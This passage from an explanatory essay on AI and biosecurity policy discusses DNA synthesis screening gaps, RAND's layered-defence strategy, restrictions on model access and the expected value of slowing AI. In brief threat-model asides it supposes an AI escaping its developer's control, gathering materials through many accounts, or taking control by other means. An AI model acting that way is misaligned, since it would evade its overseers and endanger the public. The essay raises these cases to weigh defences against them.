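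The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI also warns that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports similar concerns from American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also supported the policy, but found some of its key terms vague.

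Congress could close the gap for private buyers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January. The bill would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two, cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Those tests would matter more if AI became much better at biological design.

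A national law can't cover foreign suppliers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that they may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, without waiting for a treaty. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both customers and orders by 2030. Even if they succeed, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both, so screening would reduce the risk without removing it.

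Detecting an outbreak earlier helps, whatever caused it. If cases double every four days, noticing the disease 12 days earlier leaves health authorities with an eighth as many cases. Stockpiled masks can also protect people from many airborne diseases, including new ones, whereas a stockpiled vaccine protects only against the disease it was made for. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that screening was only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. This spending could therefore help even if both warnings about AI are wrong.

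Defences against biological attack may take longer to build than better AI. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because physical infrastructure can't improve as fast as software. That is a reason to start building defences early, although attackers also need physical equipment.

### RAND's layered defence

RAND (2026), a report led by Guerra, proposes a strategy of nine measures intended to work across many possible futures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and better tracing of who was responsible. The last two are monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

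RAND's report combines safeguards because attackers differ. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), it considered six types of attacker, from a poorly equipped individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Suppose three independent barriers each stop half of the lone attackers but only a tenth of the state programmes. Then 12.5% of the lone attackers would get past all three, compared with about 73% of the state programmes. More barriers would help with individuals, but to be deterred, a state has to believe that an attack would fail or be traced back to it.

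Outbreak preparation can contribute to that belief. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a way to save lives after an attack. Buterin made the same argument about a hostile AI.

By sharing information, companies could detect an attacker whom none of them would notice alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* gives the example of someone who tries several AI models and contacts several suppliers. The overall pattern is alarming even though each contact may look ambiguous by itself. The shared records could also expose an AI gathering materials through many accounts, but they would contain private information about honest scientists.

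RAND's strategy covers only disasters at least ten times as large as COVID-19, and it concentrates on preventing a release. Several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The hardest measures take more than four years to build, so a government that began in August 2026 would not finish them until after August 2030. That would be too late for an intelligence explosion in 2028, so existing defences such as masks and disease surveillance are more valuable to anyone who expects one then.

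### Decisions that depend on who is right

Restricting access to AI models is harder to justify to everyone. If misuse of existing models is the main danger, keeping dangerous abilities away from the public could reduce it now. If nearly all attackers would fail anyway because they lack tacit knowledge, the restrictions mostly inconvenience honest biologists. And if the main danger is an AI that escapes its developer's control, restricting public access does little, because the dangerous system may never be released. Better security inside the company would help prevent both theft and escape.

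The case for waiting is stronger when a release can't be undone. METR notes that a company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it keeps on its own computers if a later trial finds a problem. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it. Someone who expects the next trial to find large uplift therefore has good reason to delay an open release, while someone who expects no uplift will mainly see how the delay would hurt researchers.

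Slowing the development of AI itself depends even more on the framing. It would do little about misuse of models that people already have, though it would delay more capable ones. It could also delay medicines. Suppose a one-year slowdown cost a million lives through later cures and reduced the risk of extinction from an explosion by a tenth. With a 20% chance of an explosion, the expected lives saved would equal the lives lost if an explosion led to extinction about 0.6% of the time:

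0.2 × 0.00625 × 8 billion × 0.1 = 1 million.

If the probability is 1 in 100, the slowdown would save 1.6 million expected lives, enough to justify it. At 1 in 10,000, it would save 16,000, far too few to justify it. These figures count only deaths from disease. People who fear that an AI would take control by some other means would add the deaths from that, and might support a slowdown even if they thought the biological risk was negligible.
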